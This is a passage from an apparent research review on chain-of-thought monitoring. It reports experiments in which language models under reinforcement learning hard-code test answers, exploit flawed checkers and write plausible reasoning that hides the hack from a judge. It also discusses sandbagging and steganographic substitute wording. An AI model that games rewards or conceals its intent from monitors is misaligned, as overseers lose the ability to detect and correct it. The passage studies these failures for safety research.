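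### Properties the graph leaves out

The assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output excludes questions about why a model did something. Bürger and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or chose not to give it, so a monitor can't tell the difference from the output alone, but it might from the reasoning.

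For such properties, the bound on δ still holds, because its proof uses only the probabilities of Y with and without the reasoning. But the reasoning and the output no longer have to share information. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sometimes from ignorance and sometimes on purpose, and its reasoning reveals which. The reasoning then carries a great deal of information about the motive but none about the output. The division into information gap and elicitation error also fails, because even perfect knowledge of the output would not reveal the motive.

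Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may not apply to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as whether the model is aware of its situation. This is a substantial limitation because, according to Korbak and colleagues, one use of reasoning text is to give early insight into a model's goals and motives, even when the model has done nothing wrong.

Reasoning text does not always reveal what influenced a model's behaviour, even without a judge's penalty. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models prompts with irrelevant details, such as a remark that one airline had drawn criticism for its labour practices. For cases where the detail changed the model's behaviour, they asked a monitor whether the reasoning showed its influence. In the flight example, the prompt and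 the model's choice are not enough to tell whether the remark had an effect, because that depends on what the model would have chosen without it. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, the monitor detected 60 to 94% of the changes. When the detail was just mentioned in passing, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third.

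The researchers then split the detail into a chain of facts that the models could not connect without written reasoning. This raised the monitor's detection rate from 12% to 51% in everyday choices such as booking a flight. The monitor still missed about half the changes, even though the researchers had told it which detail to look for. For the Claude models, it saw only a summary of the reasoning, as an outside monitor would.

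The basic graph also doesn't represent the model's internal activations separately. In an extended version, Anwar and colleagues split Z into the written text and the activations, and their results still hold for the text alone. An ideal monitor that also reads the activations can be more accurate by at most √(2 I(Y;activations|X,text)). For an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, this limit is zero for activations from before the output begins, because the model computes them from the prompt and the text by a fixed rule that an ideal monitor could also apply. Real monitors cannot predict a model this well from its text, so an activation probe can still give them information they would miss.

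## Experiments that penalise the reasoning directly

In the example with Groups A and B, GRPO reinforced hacks that the judge missed. Anwar and colleagues tested whether this happens in real training. On three tasks, each with a known grading flaw, they compared models trained on the task reward alone with models trained on that reward plus a judge's verdict on the reasoning text.

### Three tasks with a known flaw

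The Python exercises come from MBPP, a collection of 974 beginner-level problems with three tests each, two visible and one held out. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can solve most of these exercises honestly. To make sure it would also try hacks, the researchers first fine-tuned it on programs that passed the visible tests and failed the third. The model had written these programs itself on request, in eight attempts at each of 150 exercises. The fine-tuning data contained only code, so the model saw no examples of open or hidden reasoning about a hack.

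In the mathematics task, any negative answer passes. The task uses 61,982 problems from Big-Math that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved in fewer than a tenth of its attempts. Here the prompt encouraged hacking by stating that solutions involving negative numbers would earn higher rewards.

In the third task, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct translates about a thousand statements from olympiad and undergraduate mathematics into Lean 4, and it earns the reward if the translation compiles. A translation counts as a hack if it compiles but a separate language model judges that it doesn't match the original statement. This makes the hacking rates for Lean less certain than those for Python, where running the third test shows whether a solution is a hack. However, the Lean prompt contains no hint about the flaw in the reward. Before training, the model already mistranslated many statements, for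 example by dropping a condition, so training had unfaithful translations to reinforce from the start.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the judge for all three tasks. Training lasted 1,500 steps for Python, 2,000 for mathematics and 1,000 for Lean. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, slightly higher than usual, which gives GRPO more varied attempts to select from. They also trained reference models on the true reward, which includes the held-out check.

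### Results with and without the penalty

The table shows averages over the last 100 training steps, across three random seeds for Python and mathematics and two for Lean. In the runs without a penalty, the same monitor read the reasoning, but its verdicts didn't affect the reward. The last column gives the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, calculated from the hacking rates.

| Task and reward | Hacks | Passes the true check | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if never flagging |
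|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, task reward only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Python, with judge | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
| Mathematics, task reward only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics, with judge | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Lean, task reward only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean, with judge | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On the Python exercises, the penalty reduced hacking for about 400 steps. Then the model began to write hacks that the judge didn't flag, and hacking rose again. It ended at 72%, compared with 96% without the penalty, and the penalised model also wrote more correct programs. But the reference model trained on the true reward hacked only 7% of the time and solved 78% of the exercises, so the penalised model was hacking many exercises that it could have learned to solve.

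The reversal makes sense because hacking is the more reliable way to earn the task reward once the judge stops flagging it. The penalised model passed the visible tests 97% of the time, and the reference model 85%. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the penalised model satisfied the flawed checker 98% of the time and the reference model 26%, and in Lean, where the figures were 99% and 41%.

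By the end of the Python runs, the monitor was right about as often as one that never flags anything. It may have flagged almost nothing, or its flags may have had little to do with hacking. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained another model in the same way and chose a checkpoint that often hacked without revealing it. The monitor flagged only 1.4% of that model's hacks and 2.9% of its other outputs, so a flagged response was less likely to be a hack than an unflagged one.

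In mathematics, the penalty slowed the rise in hacking but barely changed the final rate. It had a larger effect on how many hacks the monitor caught. Almost every rollout was a hack, so the monitor's accuracy is close to the share of hacks it caught, which was about 32% without the penalty and between 3% and 7% with it. The reasoning therefore no longer revealed most hacks even without the penalty, and the penalty removed most of the remaining evidence.

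The penalty did worst on Lean. The researchers say hacking rose more slowly with the judge than without it, but it ended higher, at 98% compared with 85%. Faithful translations almost disappeared.

The judge's mistakes may explain this. Its total accuracy in the final steps of the penalised runs was only 0.8%, so it can have caught at most 0.8% of the hacks. Its accuracy was also lower than that of a monitor that never flags, so it must have flagged about half or more of the few rollouts that were not hacks. These errors give hacks a higher average reward than honest attempts, which adds to the incentive to hack. The monitor also wrongly flagged at least 14% of the reference model's rollouts, even though that model rarely hacked. A model that works seriously on a hard translation may well discuss what to simplify or leave out, and the judge's instructions treated such remarks as possible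 signs of bad faith.

Anwar and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. They report that it fell further with the penalty than without it on all three tasks, but the final average is lower with the penalty only for mathematics (−0.160 against −0.116 nats), and slightly higher for Python and Lean. The estimator is also rough, since it gives negative values and true mutual information can't be negative.

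Changes over the course of training give better evidence. In the penalised Python runs, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.87 in mathematics and −0.1 in Lean. The case that the monitor failed because the text lost information about the output is therefore reasonably strong for Python and mathematics but weak for Lean.

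### Other judges and other models

These results could have depended on one weak judge, so Anwar and colleagues repeated the Python runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge. Hacking was again delayed and then returned, and the model again ended up writing reasonable-looking reasoning alongside hard-coded programs.

The Llama judge did better in mathematics, but only after the researchers rewrote its instructions. With the instructions written for Qwen, it flagged 53% of the examples that were not hacks. The researchers tuned new instructions on 1,000 saved responses, half of them hacks. The new instructions described the negative-number flaw and required clear evidence before the judge flagged anything. The false alarm rate fell to 13%, close to the Qwen judge's 10% on the same examples.

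With this judge, the penalty worked in two of three runs. Hacking stayed low, and the model gave correct answers about as often as a model trained on the true reward. In the other run, nearly every answer became a hack and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The task, starting model and judge were the same each time, so the difference came from chance in training. This would make sense if the result depends on whether the model produces an unflagged hack before the penalty has made hacking rare. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good enough. A developer who looked only at the judge's flags would have seen few in all three runs, including the one that failed.

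Changing the model made less difference. On the Python exercises, the researchers tried Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. All three ended up hacking despite the penalty. In mathematics, the DeepSeek model came to hack almost every time, with or without the judge. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also kept hacking at a high rate, although its penalised runs became unstable after 800 steps. SmolLM3-3B couldn't keep to the required format in mathematics, so it provides no evidence there.

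For Lean, the researchers trained Gemma-4-12B-IT with three seeds. Its hacking rate rose from 5.6% to 83% with the task reward alone and to 98% with the penalty. The monitor's final accuracy was 17% without the penalty and 2% with it. These figures are close to those for the Qwen model, so the evidence that the penalty led to more hacking on this task comes from more than two seeds of a single model. For Gemma, the mutual-information estimate did fall much further with the penalty (to 0.003 nats) than without it (to 0.025 nats).

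Earlier demonstrations of obfuscation under a joint task and monitor reward had used closed company infrastructure, according to *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026). That work reproduces the effect on open models in two settings, the MBPP exercises and a task called Largest Island. An honest solution can earn the reward on MBPP, but only a hack can on Largest Island. Obfuscation appeared in both, so it doesn't require a task on which honesty never pays. (Activation probes still detected the hacks after the monitor had stopped doing so.)

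Anwar and colleagues' models in these experiments have between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and their judges have 7 or 8 billion. It is hard to tell how a larger scale would change the results. A stronger judge should be harder to fool, as the rewritten Llama instructions suggest, but a stronger model would also produce more convincing reasoning. The researchers also made the hacks easy to find, with fine-tuning for Python and hints for mathematics, so the hacking rates don't measure how often a model would find a hack by itself. They are more informative about what a penalty does once a model has found one, and the Lean runs show that a model can do so without a hint.

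### Readable, detailed reasoning that hides the hack

Anwar and colleagues checked whether obfuscated reasoning looks strange or thin, as a developer might expect. They used the two ratings from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, legibility and coverage. GPT-5.4-mini scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on each. A coverage score of 1 means that the text contains just a few of the relevant steps.

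| Task | Coverage, task reward only | Coverage, with judge | Legibility, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.81 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.95 |
| Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4.00 |

Legibility was near its maximum everywhere. Coverage rose with the penalty in Python and mathematics, although the reasoning had become less useful for detecting hacks. In mathematics, the ratings barely distinguished the penalised model, which almost always hacked and scored 3.27 for coverage, from a model trained with an added mutual-information reward, which hacked about 1% of the time and scored 3.33.

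This is largely because the coverage rating measures whether the necessary reasoning is present, with no deduction when other parts of the text contradict the final answer. A sound derivation followed by an unrelated negative number can therefore score well.

The designers of the ratings say explicitly that the ratings don't test whether the reasoning matches the output, and that catching a model that plans a safe response and then gives a harmful one requires a separate evaluation. They apply the ratings only to correct answers on hard problems, where the model must have done some real reasoning. Before using the rater, they checked that it detected when they had encoded a text or removed steps from it. Those checks damage the text, but in the penalised runs the text can be intact, and the problem is that the model then does something different from what it wrote.

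Coverage probably rose because the judge's instructions favoured detail. For Python, they listed the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking. For mathematics, one criterion was whether the response contained a logical, step-by-step process. A model can satisfy both by writing more reasoning, whatever it does afterwards. On the Python exercises, the penalised models wrote the longest responses in the comparison, for both sizes of Qwen. In Lean, most of the judge's criteria concerned signs that the model was distorting the statement, and coverage didn't rise.

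Coverage in the unpenalised Python runs was low, at 0.81, so the text contained few of the steps that led to the program. The monitor was 92% accurate on these runs, but it may have flagged many of the hacks because a general solution was missing, not because the model admitted to hard-coding. If so, accuracy fell to 28% partly because the model added reasoning to satisfy the judge, and not only because it removed admissions.

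### Where the reasoning goes

If a model keeps hacking but no longer writes about it, the decision to hack may have moved into its activations, or the text may still express it in a form the judge doesn't recognise. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, distinguish three ways in which a model's reasoning text can relate to its behaviour:

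- Text is *vacuous* if the model makes no use of it. Deleting the text would not change the output.
- Reasoning is *internalised* if the model uses the computation it performs while writing, but the particular words don't matter. Other text of the same length could serve as well.
- Text is *load-bearing* if the words carry information that the model later uses. Changing the words would change the output.

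If a model obfuscates its reasoning but still relies on the text to do the task, a developer might recover the relevant information with a better monitor. But if the text is vacuous or the reasoning is internalised, the text may not contain that information.

Skaf and colleagues built a test that can separate these cases. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to follow a coin through a series of flips. The prompt gives the coin's starting side and whether each flip landed on the same side as before, and the model has to name the final side. The model normally keeps track by writing down the coin's side after each flip. The researchers penalised the words it used for this, with a simple program that lowered the reward for each forbidden word it found in the reasoning. A separate penalty for very short responses prevented the model from avoiding the words by writing nothing.

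In the run that succeeded, the model replaced the forbidden words with others and kept tracking the coin in its text. To test whether it relied on the new words, the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning on 320 problems. When they supplied only the label of the first flip, accuracy stayed at 98%. When they also filled in the same side for that flip on every problem, using the model's own substitute words, accuracy fell to 56% for one side and 55% for the other.

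A fixed side is correct in roughly half of the problems, so a model that trusts the entry in its text and continues from there should be right about half the time. The measured accuracy was close to that. If the model had been tracking the coin in its activations, it could have ignored the false entry. The test is good evidence that the model relied on the text, even though the penalty program no longer flagged anything in it.

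The researchers also tested how far such a habit spreads. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what the characters in short stories know and believe, and penalised it for writing a small set of characters' names in its reasoning. The model learned to avoid other names too, including names that did not appear in training. Its accuracy dropped when the names almost vanished from its reasoning and recovered as it developed other ways to refer to the characters.

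These results transfer only partly to language-model judges, which can usually recognise a paraphrase that a word list can't. The researchers used PPO rather than GRPO, and the tasks contained no reward hack, so the penalty hid a legitimate method. The substitution was also hard to learn. Only one of three coin-flip runs converged, and convergence was faster when the researchers added ready-made high-scoring responses to the training data, which suggests the model rarely found the solution by chance. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that the reasoning in Skaf and colleagues' experiments stays legible. They find that models have much more trouble learning to reason inside text that appears to be about something else.

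Internalised reasoning can also result from a penalty. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to solve simple equations with one unknown. The judge read the reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the model received extra reward when the judge predicted a wrong answer. This incentive is artificial, but it directly penalises text that the model needs.

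Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to make the judge reject almost all its reasoning by leaving out steps and working them out in its activations. Its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100. The model sometimes got the missing steps wrong, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to almost 60%. A 7-billion-parameter version also fooled the judge almost completely, but without losing as much accuracy. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions to account for missing steps, the larger model took much longer to fool it but eventually succeeded about 90% of the time.

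Larger models can also do some useful work without any relevant text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told 13 models to answer immediately, with or without a sequence of irrelevant filler tokens before the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any of them, but it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. Part of the gain may not come from extra work on the problem, because in one test with Qwen3-235B it persisted even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using information from the question.

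The hacks in Anwar and colleagues' three main tasks require much less than this. Even honest work on the Python exercises hardly depends on the reasoning text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 69.4% of them in one attempt with reasoning and 68.4% without. Reasoning does help with honest solutions in mathematics, where it raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 16% to 34% on a sample of 100. But a model that gives a negative number whatever the problem doesn't need the derivation it writes first. The text in these runs is therefore probably close to vacuous for the hack, and a model can drop an admission from it without impairing the hack.

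This makes obfuscation easy in the three tasks. It would be harder for a hack that needed a long plan, because a model that carried out the plan internally would risk the kind of errors the smaller model made on the equations. The larger model's results on the same equations suggest that this risk falls as models become more capable.

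## Experiments in which the reasoning is not penalised

In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean runs, the monitor missed most hacks even when its verdicts had no effect on the reward, so the judge's penalty can't explain those misses. Measuring what a penalty adds requires first knowing how informative the reasoning stays when training grades only the output. Yan and Hewitt tested this with larger models and a design that isolates the effect of a flawed reward.

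### Two copies of a model, two rewards

Yan and Hewitt trained two copies of each base model on the same prompts. They trained the control copy with the true reward and the other with a flawed reward that favoured different behaviour. Both rewards depended only on the output, so any systematic difference between the copies comes from how the output was graded.

Many earlier studies put a cue in the prompt instead, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and check whether the reasoning reveals the cue's influence. Yan and Hewitt consider this too easy for the monitor, which can succeed by matching the cue in the prompt to a mention of it in the reasoning. In their design the prompt says nothing about the flaw. They used three tasks:

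- **Length.** The prompt asks for a response of at most N words. The control earns its reward by staying within the limit and the other copy by exceeding it. N was between 909 and 1,472, set separately for each base model so that about nine in ten of its earlier responses were shorter.
- **Judging.** The model divides a preference score between two responses, one labelled as Gemini's and one as Claude's, that human raters had liked equally. The true reward is highest for an even split, and the flawed reward is highest for giving 0.9 to Gemini.
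- **Coding.** The model solves LeetCode problems of medium or high difficulty, with ten tests each. The true reward requires all ten to pass. The flawed reward requires at least one to pass and at least one to fail.

In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, a correct program earns no reward, which is more unusual than a gap in the tests. Honest work earns less than the hack in all three of their tasks, so their hacking rates don't measure how often a model would hack if both earned the same reward. In Anwar and colleagues' Python task, a correct program and a hard-coded one did earn the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) used the more ordinary flaw, rewarding code repairs only for passing visible tests. The pass rate on those tests approached 100% while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%, and the model increasingly wrote lookup tables of expected answers.

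The base models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters. Each combination was trained with three random seeds, for a total of 54 training runs. The copies trained on flawed rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, and the controls 5%. A monitor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read the prompt, the intended task and the reasoning, and flagged only 18% of the hacks.

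### How to read the monitorability score

Yan and Hewitt's main score multiplies the share of hacks that the monitor catches by the share of other rollouts that it does not flag. They adjust the first share so that the monitor doesn't have to catch ordinary errors that count as hacks but that the flawed reward didn't cause.

Suppose the copy with the flawed reward hacks 60% of the time and the control 15%. The flawed reward then accounts for three-quarters of the first copy's hacks. If the monitor flags 30% of that copy's hacks, the adjusted catch rate is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.40. If it also leaves 90% of that copy's other rollouts and 90% of the control's rollouts unflagged, the score is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. (When the last two rates differ, the score uses their geometric mean.) A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, so a high hacking rate can't inflate the score as it inflates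 accuracy.

However, a monitor that flags few rollouts gets a low score even if all its flags are correct. If the control never hacks, a monitor that flags rollouts by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while one that catches 18% of the hacks with no false alarms scores 0.18. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is uninformative. In these experiments it mostly reflects missed hacks, which Yan and Hewitt identify as the monitor's main failure.

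The table averages their results over the three base models. The weaker monitor ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | Hacks, true reward | Hacks, flawed reward | Score, stronger monitor | Score, weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Coding | 14% | 62% | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A second score measures how well the monitor can identify which of the two rewards a model was trained on. It averaged 0.17 with the stronger monitor and never exceeded 0.34.

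The monitorability scores stayed low while hacking rose. They did not fall from a high starting point, as "degrades" in the paper's title might suggest. At the start of training the two copies are the same model, so there are no hacks attributable to the flawed reward for a monitor to catch. The runs show that models can learn to hack without ever learning to write about it.

### Reasoning about the stated task, or hardly reasoning

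On the length task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the prompt's word limit, then wrote up to three times that many words. On the judging task, the reasoning rarely discussed a preference for one company's model. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about what its prompt contains, while training still moves its output towards whatever earns reward.

GRPO credits a rollout as a whole, so it reinforces a paragraph about respecting the word limit whenever an overlong answer follows. The reward favours replacing that paragraph with an honest plan only if the plan makes the overlong answer more likely.

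On the coding task, the two gpt-oss models came to write little more than "Output code" before the program in some seeds. In others, they kept drafting the program in their reasoning, and the monitor could look for mistakes in the draft. The score for gpt-oss-20b was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so chance in training largely determined whether the reasoning was useful. Even in the better runs, the monitor did something close to reading the output early, because it caught the hack by finding a bug in the draft and didn't depend on the model stating any intent to include one.

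Yan and Hewitt also cite reports that grading outputs can by itself make reasoning less revealing, because the same model writes both.

### Better monitors and vaguer prompts

Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the main score by 0.09 on average. The gains came from the length and coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna detected when the reasoning listed so many topics that the answer would probably be too long, and it was better at checking draft programs. On the judging task, it detected hardly any more hacks than GPT-4.1 mini. Yan and Hewitt conclude that a more capable monitor helps only where the reasoning contains information that predicts the rewarded behaviour.

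In another test, however, the researchers gave the hacking models' reasoning to the untrained base models, which then wrote the outputs. The base models exceeded the word limit 85 to 93% of the time and favoured Gemini 75 to 93% of the time, although the researchers had designed both tasks so that a model would have to learn the behaviour. The reasoning therefore carried information about the output that the monitor failed to use.

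In the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the scores themselves, which the base model copied, but it left out the bias behind them. A score of 0.9 for Gemini on a single pair looks like an honest opinion to a monitor that isn't told that human raters liked the two responses equally. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this is closer to an elicitation error than to an information gap, because the monitor could see what the model was about to output but misjudged whether it was a hack. A monitor that compared many rollouts might detect that Gemini nearly always won.

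In the coding experiments, by contrast, the base models given the hacking models' reasoning produced hacks 26 to 36% of the time, compared with 59 to 67% for the trained models. Much of the tendency to write failing programs was apparently not in the text of the reasoning.

All these prompts stated an intent that the flawed reward contradicted, and this contradiction might have kept the models' reasoning on the official task. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the length experiment without the word limit in the prompt. They couldn't do the same for the other tasks, because a request for code implies that the code should be correct.

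| Base model | Hacks, limit stated | Hacks, limit removed | Score, limit stated | Score, limit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 100% | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 100% | 66% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19, so the monitor can fail without an explicit contradiction. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed more topics for the answer to cover, which helped the monitor predict its length. Longer reasoning wasn't enough by itself, since without the limit gpt-oss-20b wrote slightly more reasoning than gpt-oss-120b (250 words against 236) but scored less than half as much. The word "hack" is also a little strained here, because a model that was never given a limit has no violation to reveal in its reasoning. The monitor can only succeed by predicting how long the answer will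 be.

### A drift penalty also acts on the reasoning

Yan and Hewitt's training objective contains no penalty for drifting from the starting model. When developers add one, it normally covers the reasoning as well as the output, so it may affect even reasoning that no judge reads. Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied this effect in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026).

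Researchers trained open models on coding problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The instructions described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them. The models earned reward for passing the tests by any means and for putting their reasoning in the right tags, and they learned to cheat. A language model then checked each rollout for *unfaithful* reasoning, which doesn't match the output, such as an earnest attempt at the problem followed by a hack.

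With Olmo-3-32b, the reasoning was consistently less faithful across three seeds when training included a KL penalty. In the single comparison with Qwen-2.5-32b, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it with the penalty. The coefficient β was only 0.02, and the KL term made up about 2 to 3% of the total loss.

A KL penalty can be rewritten as a small reward or cost for each token *t*, given the text before it:

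$$-\beta \ln \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi_0(t)}$$

where π is the current model's probability of the token and π₀ the starting model's. Suppose the trained model came to write, almost every time, a sentence about cheating that the starting model would write once in a thousand attempts. At β = 0.02 the sentence would cost about 0.02 × ln 1000, or 0.14. That is little compared with the 4 points for a successful hack (ignoring the rescaling of advantages), but if the model can hack without the sentence, it gains nothing by paying the cost.

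The researchers favour this explanation, in which the KL penalty suppresses sentences about the hack. It fits their finding that the reasoning stayed much closer to the starting model's in the unfaithful runs than in runs that rewarded faithfulness. But the penalty also covers the code, and the starting model would seldom write a hack after reasoning earnestly about the task. Stating the plan to hack first would make that code more likely under the starting model and so reduce the penalty on it. The formula for the KL optimum implies that the penalty favours silence overall only if the starting model was more likely to hack silently than openly.

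UK AISI also ran a version that applied the penalty only to the code, so the models were not penalised for stating their plans openly. The rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by only about half, so the penalty's suppression of open plans cannot be the only cause. Another may be habits from earlier training on genuine solutions, which the researchers suggest for Qwen. They doubt that the models had simply memorised the three hacks, since Olmo learned the same hacks and described them when there was no KL penalty.

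For this to matter in commercial training, models must be able to hack without writing out how. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini in environments with known flaws, and the models could almost always find the exploit without reasoning text. It is less clear how common the penalty is. Most of the open training pipelines that the researchers know of include it or something equivalent, but some recent methods drop it, and the leading companies don't publish these details. The three hacks were also simple and worked on every problem, which makes them easier to carry out without written reasoning than most real exploits would be.

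In these experiments, models that hacked with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often on separate misalignment tests as models that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about a hack may learn the misbehaviour more deeply. If so, keeping the reasoning monitorable would not make the hacking harmless.

### Training that makes ungraded reasoning more informative

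Output-only training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, rewarding only accuracy and format. They put hints in test prompts and measured how well a monitor could detect from the reasoning that a hint had affected the answer. Their score is the share of these cases that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of other cases that it did not flag.

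In the first 300 steps the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. These figures use the best early checkpoint of each run, which somewhat inflates the gains. After step 300 the score changed by between −0.04 and +0.09. Training on instructions with checkable constraints helped most at first, while training on science questions made Qwen3-4B's reasoning less monitorable on some tests. In a separate comparison on the DeepSeek model, training on easy problems gave an average score of 0.39 and training on hard ones gave 0.21.

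Xiong and colleagues warn against taking the gains as proof that models rely more on their reasoning. Higher scores were associated with more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that earlier work by Chen and colleagues found a similar early plateau. Chen and colleagues also found that models left reward hacks out of their reasoning even though they had not been trained against a monitor.

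Indirect pressure on the reasoning doesn't always make models leave out what influenced their answers either. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes models trained with GRPO on maths problems, where correct answers earned less reward the longer they were. When a hint changed their answer to a multiple-choice question, the trained models were more likely to give the hint as a reason. Shorter responses explained only part of this increase. For the most strongly penalised model, about 59% of it remained after adjusting for length, and the researchers don't know why.

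These results are compatible with Yan and Hewitt's, because the tests differ in where the influence comes from. A hint is in the prompt, which models tend to reason about, whereas no prompt described the flawed rewards in Yan and Hewitt's tasks. This difference may also help explain why Olmo, whose instructions had described the hacks, wrote openly about them when there was no KL penalty. A developer who tests a model with planted hints could therefore get a reassuring score and still miss a hack that the model learned from the reward.

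### Why an experiment needs an arm without the penalty

Anwar and colleagues compared the penalised runs with runs that used the task reward alone. The judge's penalty accounts for most of the monitor's failure on the Python exercises but less than a third of it in mathematics, and on Lean the monitor had little success for the penalty to reduce. Someone who saw only the penalised runs would have found three similar failures and blamed the penalty equally for each.

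The unpenalised arm has to use the same training setup as the penalised arm, including the KL coefficient, but without the judge. If only the penalised run had a KL term, researchers could mistake silence caused by that term for an effect of the judge. Each arm also needs several seeds. Yan and Hewitt's coding runs varied so much without any penalty that comparing single runs could show a large effect of the judge, or none, by chance.

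A fuller experiment would have four arms, testing a true and a flawed task reward, each with and without a judge. The arm with a true reward and a judge would show how the penalty changes reasoning when there is little hacking to conceal. If honest models also learned to avoid certain words or write longer explanations, the same changes in hacking models would be weak evidence of concealment.

Removing the judge removes only one source of pressure on the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's models hacked silently with no judge and no KL term, so never grading the reasoning doesn't ensure that it stays informative. The problem may also grow as models become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining improves what models can do without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control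 over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but takes them together as a sign that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

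## What a low suspicion score shows about behaviour

In Anwar and colleagues' runs with the rewritten Llama judge, few flags could mean either little hacking or a lot of it. Zhou and Tao (2026) studied this ambiguity in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained a model several times, changing only the random seed, and compared the monitor's final score with what the model's code did.

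Zhou and Tao used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 120 steps on 400 MBPP exercises, with eight rollouts per group. Each prompt showed one test, which determined the task reward, and they held out two more. The model had to write at least 40 words of reasoning before its code. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour was small. In a run without a monitor, 98% of the final 128 rollouts passed the visible test but failed a held-out one. Zhou and Tao reviewed these hacks by hand and found that 82% hard-coded the answer to the visible test.

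### Measuring how early a model commits

Zhou and Tao trained mainly against monitors that measure whether the model has settled on its answer before it finishes reasoning. These monitors are not language-model judges and don't assess what the reasoning says. A model that is going to return the expected value from the prompt could do so from the first line of its reasoning, whereas a model working out an algorithm should need more of it.

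To score a rollout, the researchers cut off its reasoning at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90% of its length. At each cut they made the model write its code immediately, four times, and counted how many of the four programs matched the one it had submitted. The score is a weighted average of the five results:

$$\psi = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here c_j is the share of matching programs at cut *j*, and the weights w_j sum to 1 and are largest for the middle cuts. A model that gives the same hard-coded program at every cut scores 1. One that arrives at its program only by the 75% cut scores 0.34. Zhou and Tao call this monitor Self-Commitment Latency (SCL). They also tested Cut, a version that needs less compute because it uses only the 25% cut.

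Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) had already used early answers to audit models. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, they cut a model's reasoning short and measured how early its answer could earn the reward. One of their tasks had the same negative-number flaw as Anwar and colleagues' mathematics task, and the model learned to reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. This left little for a text monitor to detect, but when the model was forced to answer early, its answers were already negative. On the maths tasks, the measure scored over 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter text monitor on F1, which combines catching hacks with avoiding false alarms.

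In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward with the model's own final answer, so the method also works where no one can check correctness. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school maths problems with and without the answer as a hint. The model typically committed to an answer after 3% of its reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. They point out that the method detects early commitment, which isn't necessarily hacking, because a model may also commit early when it solves an easy problem honestly.

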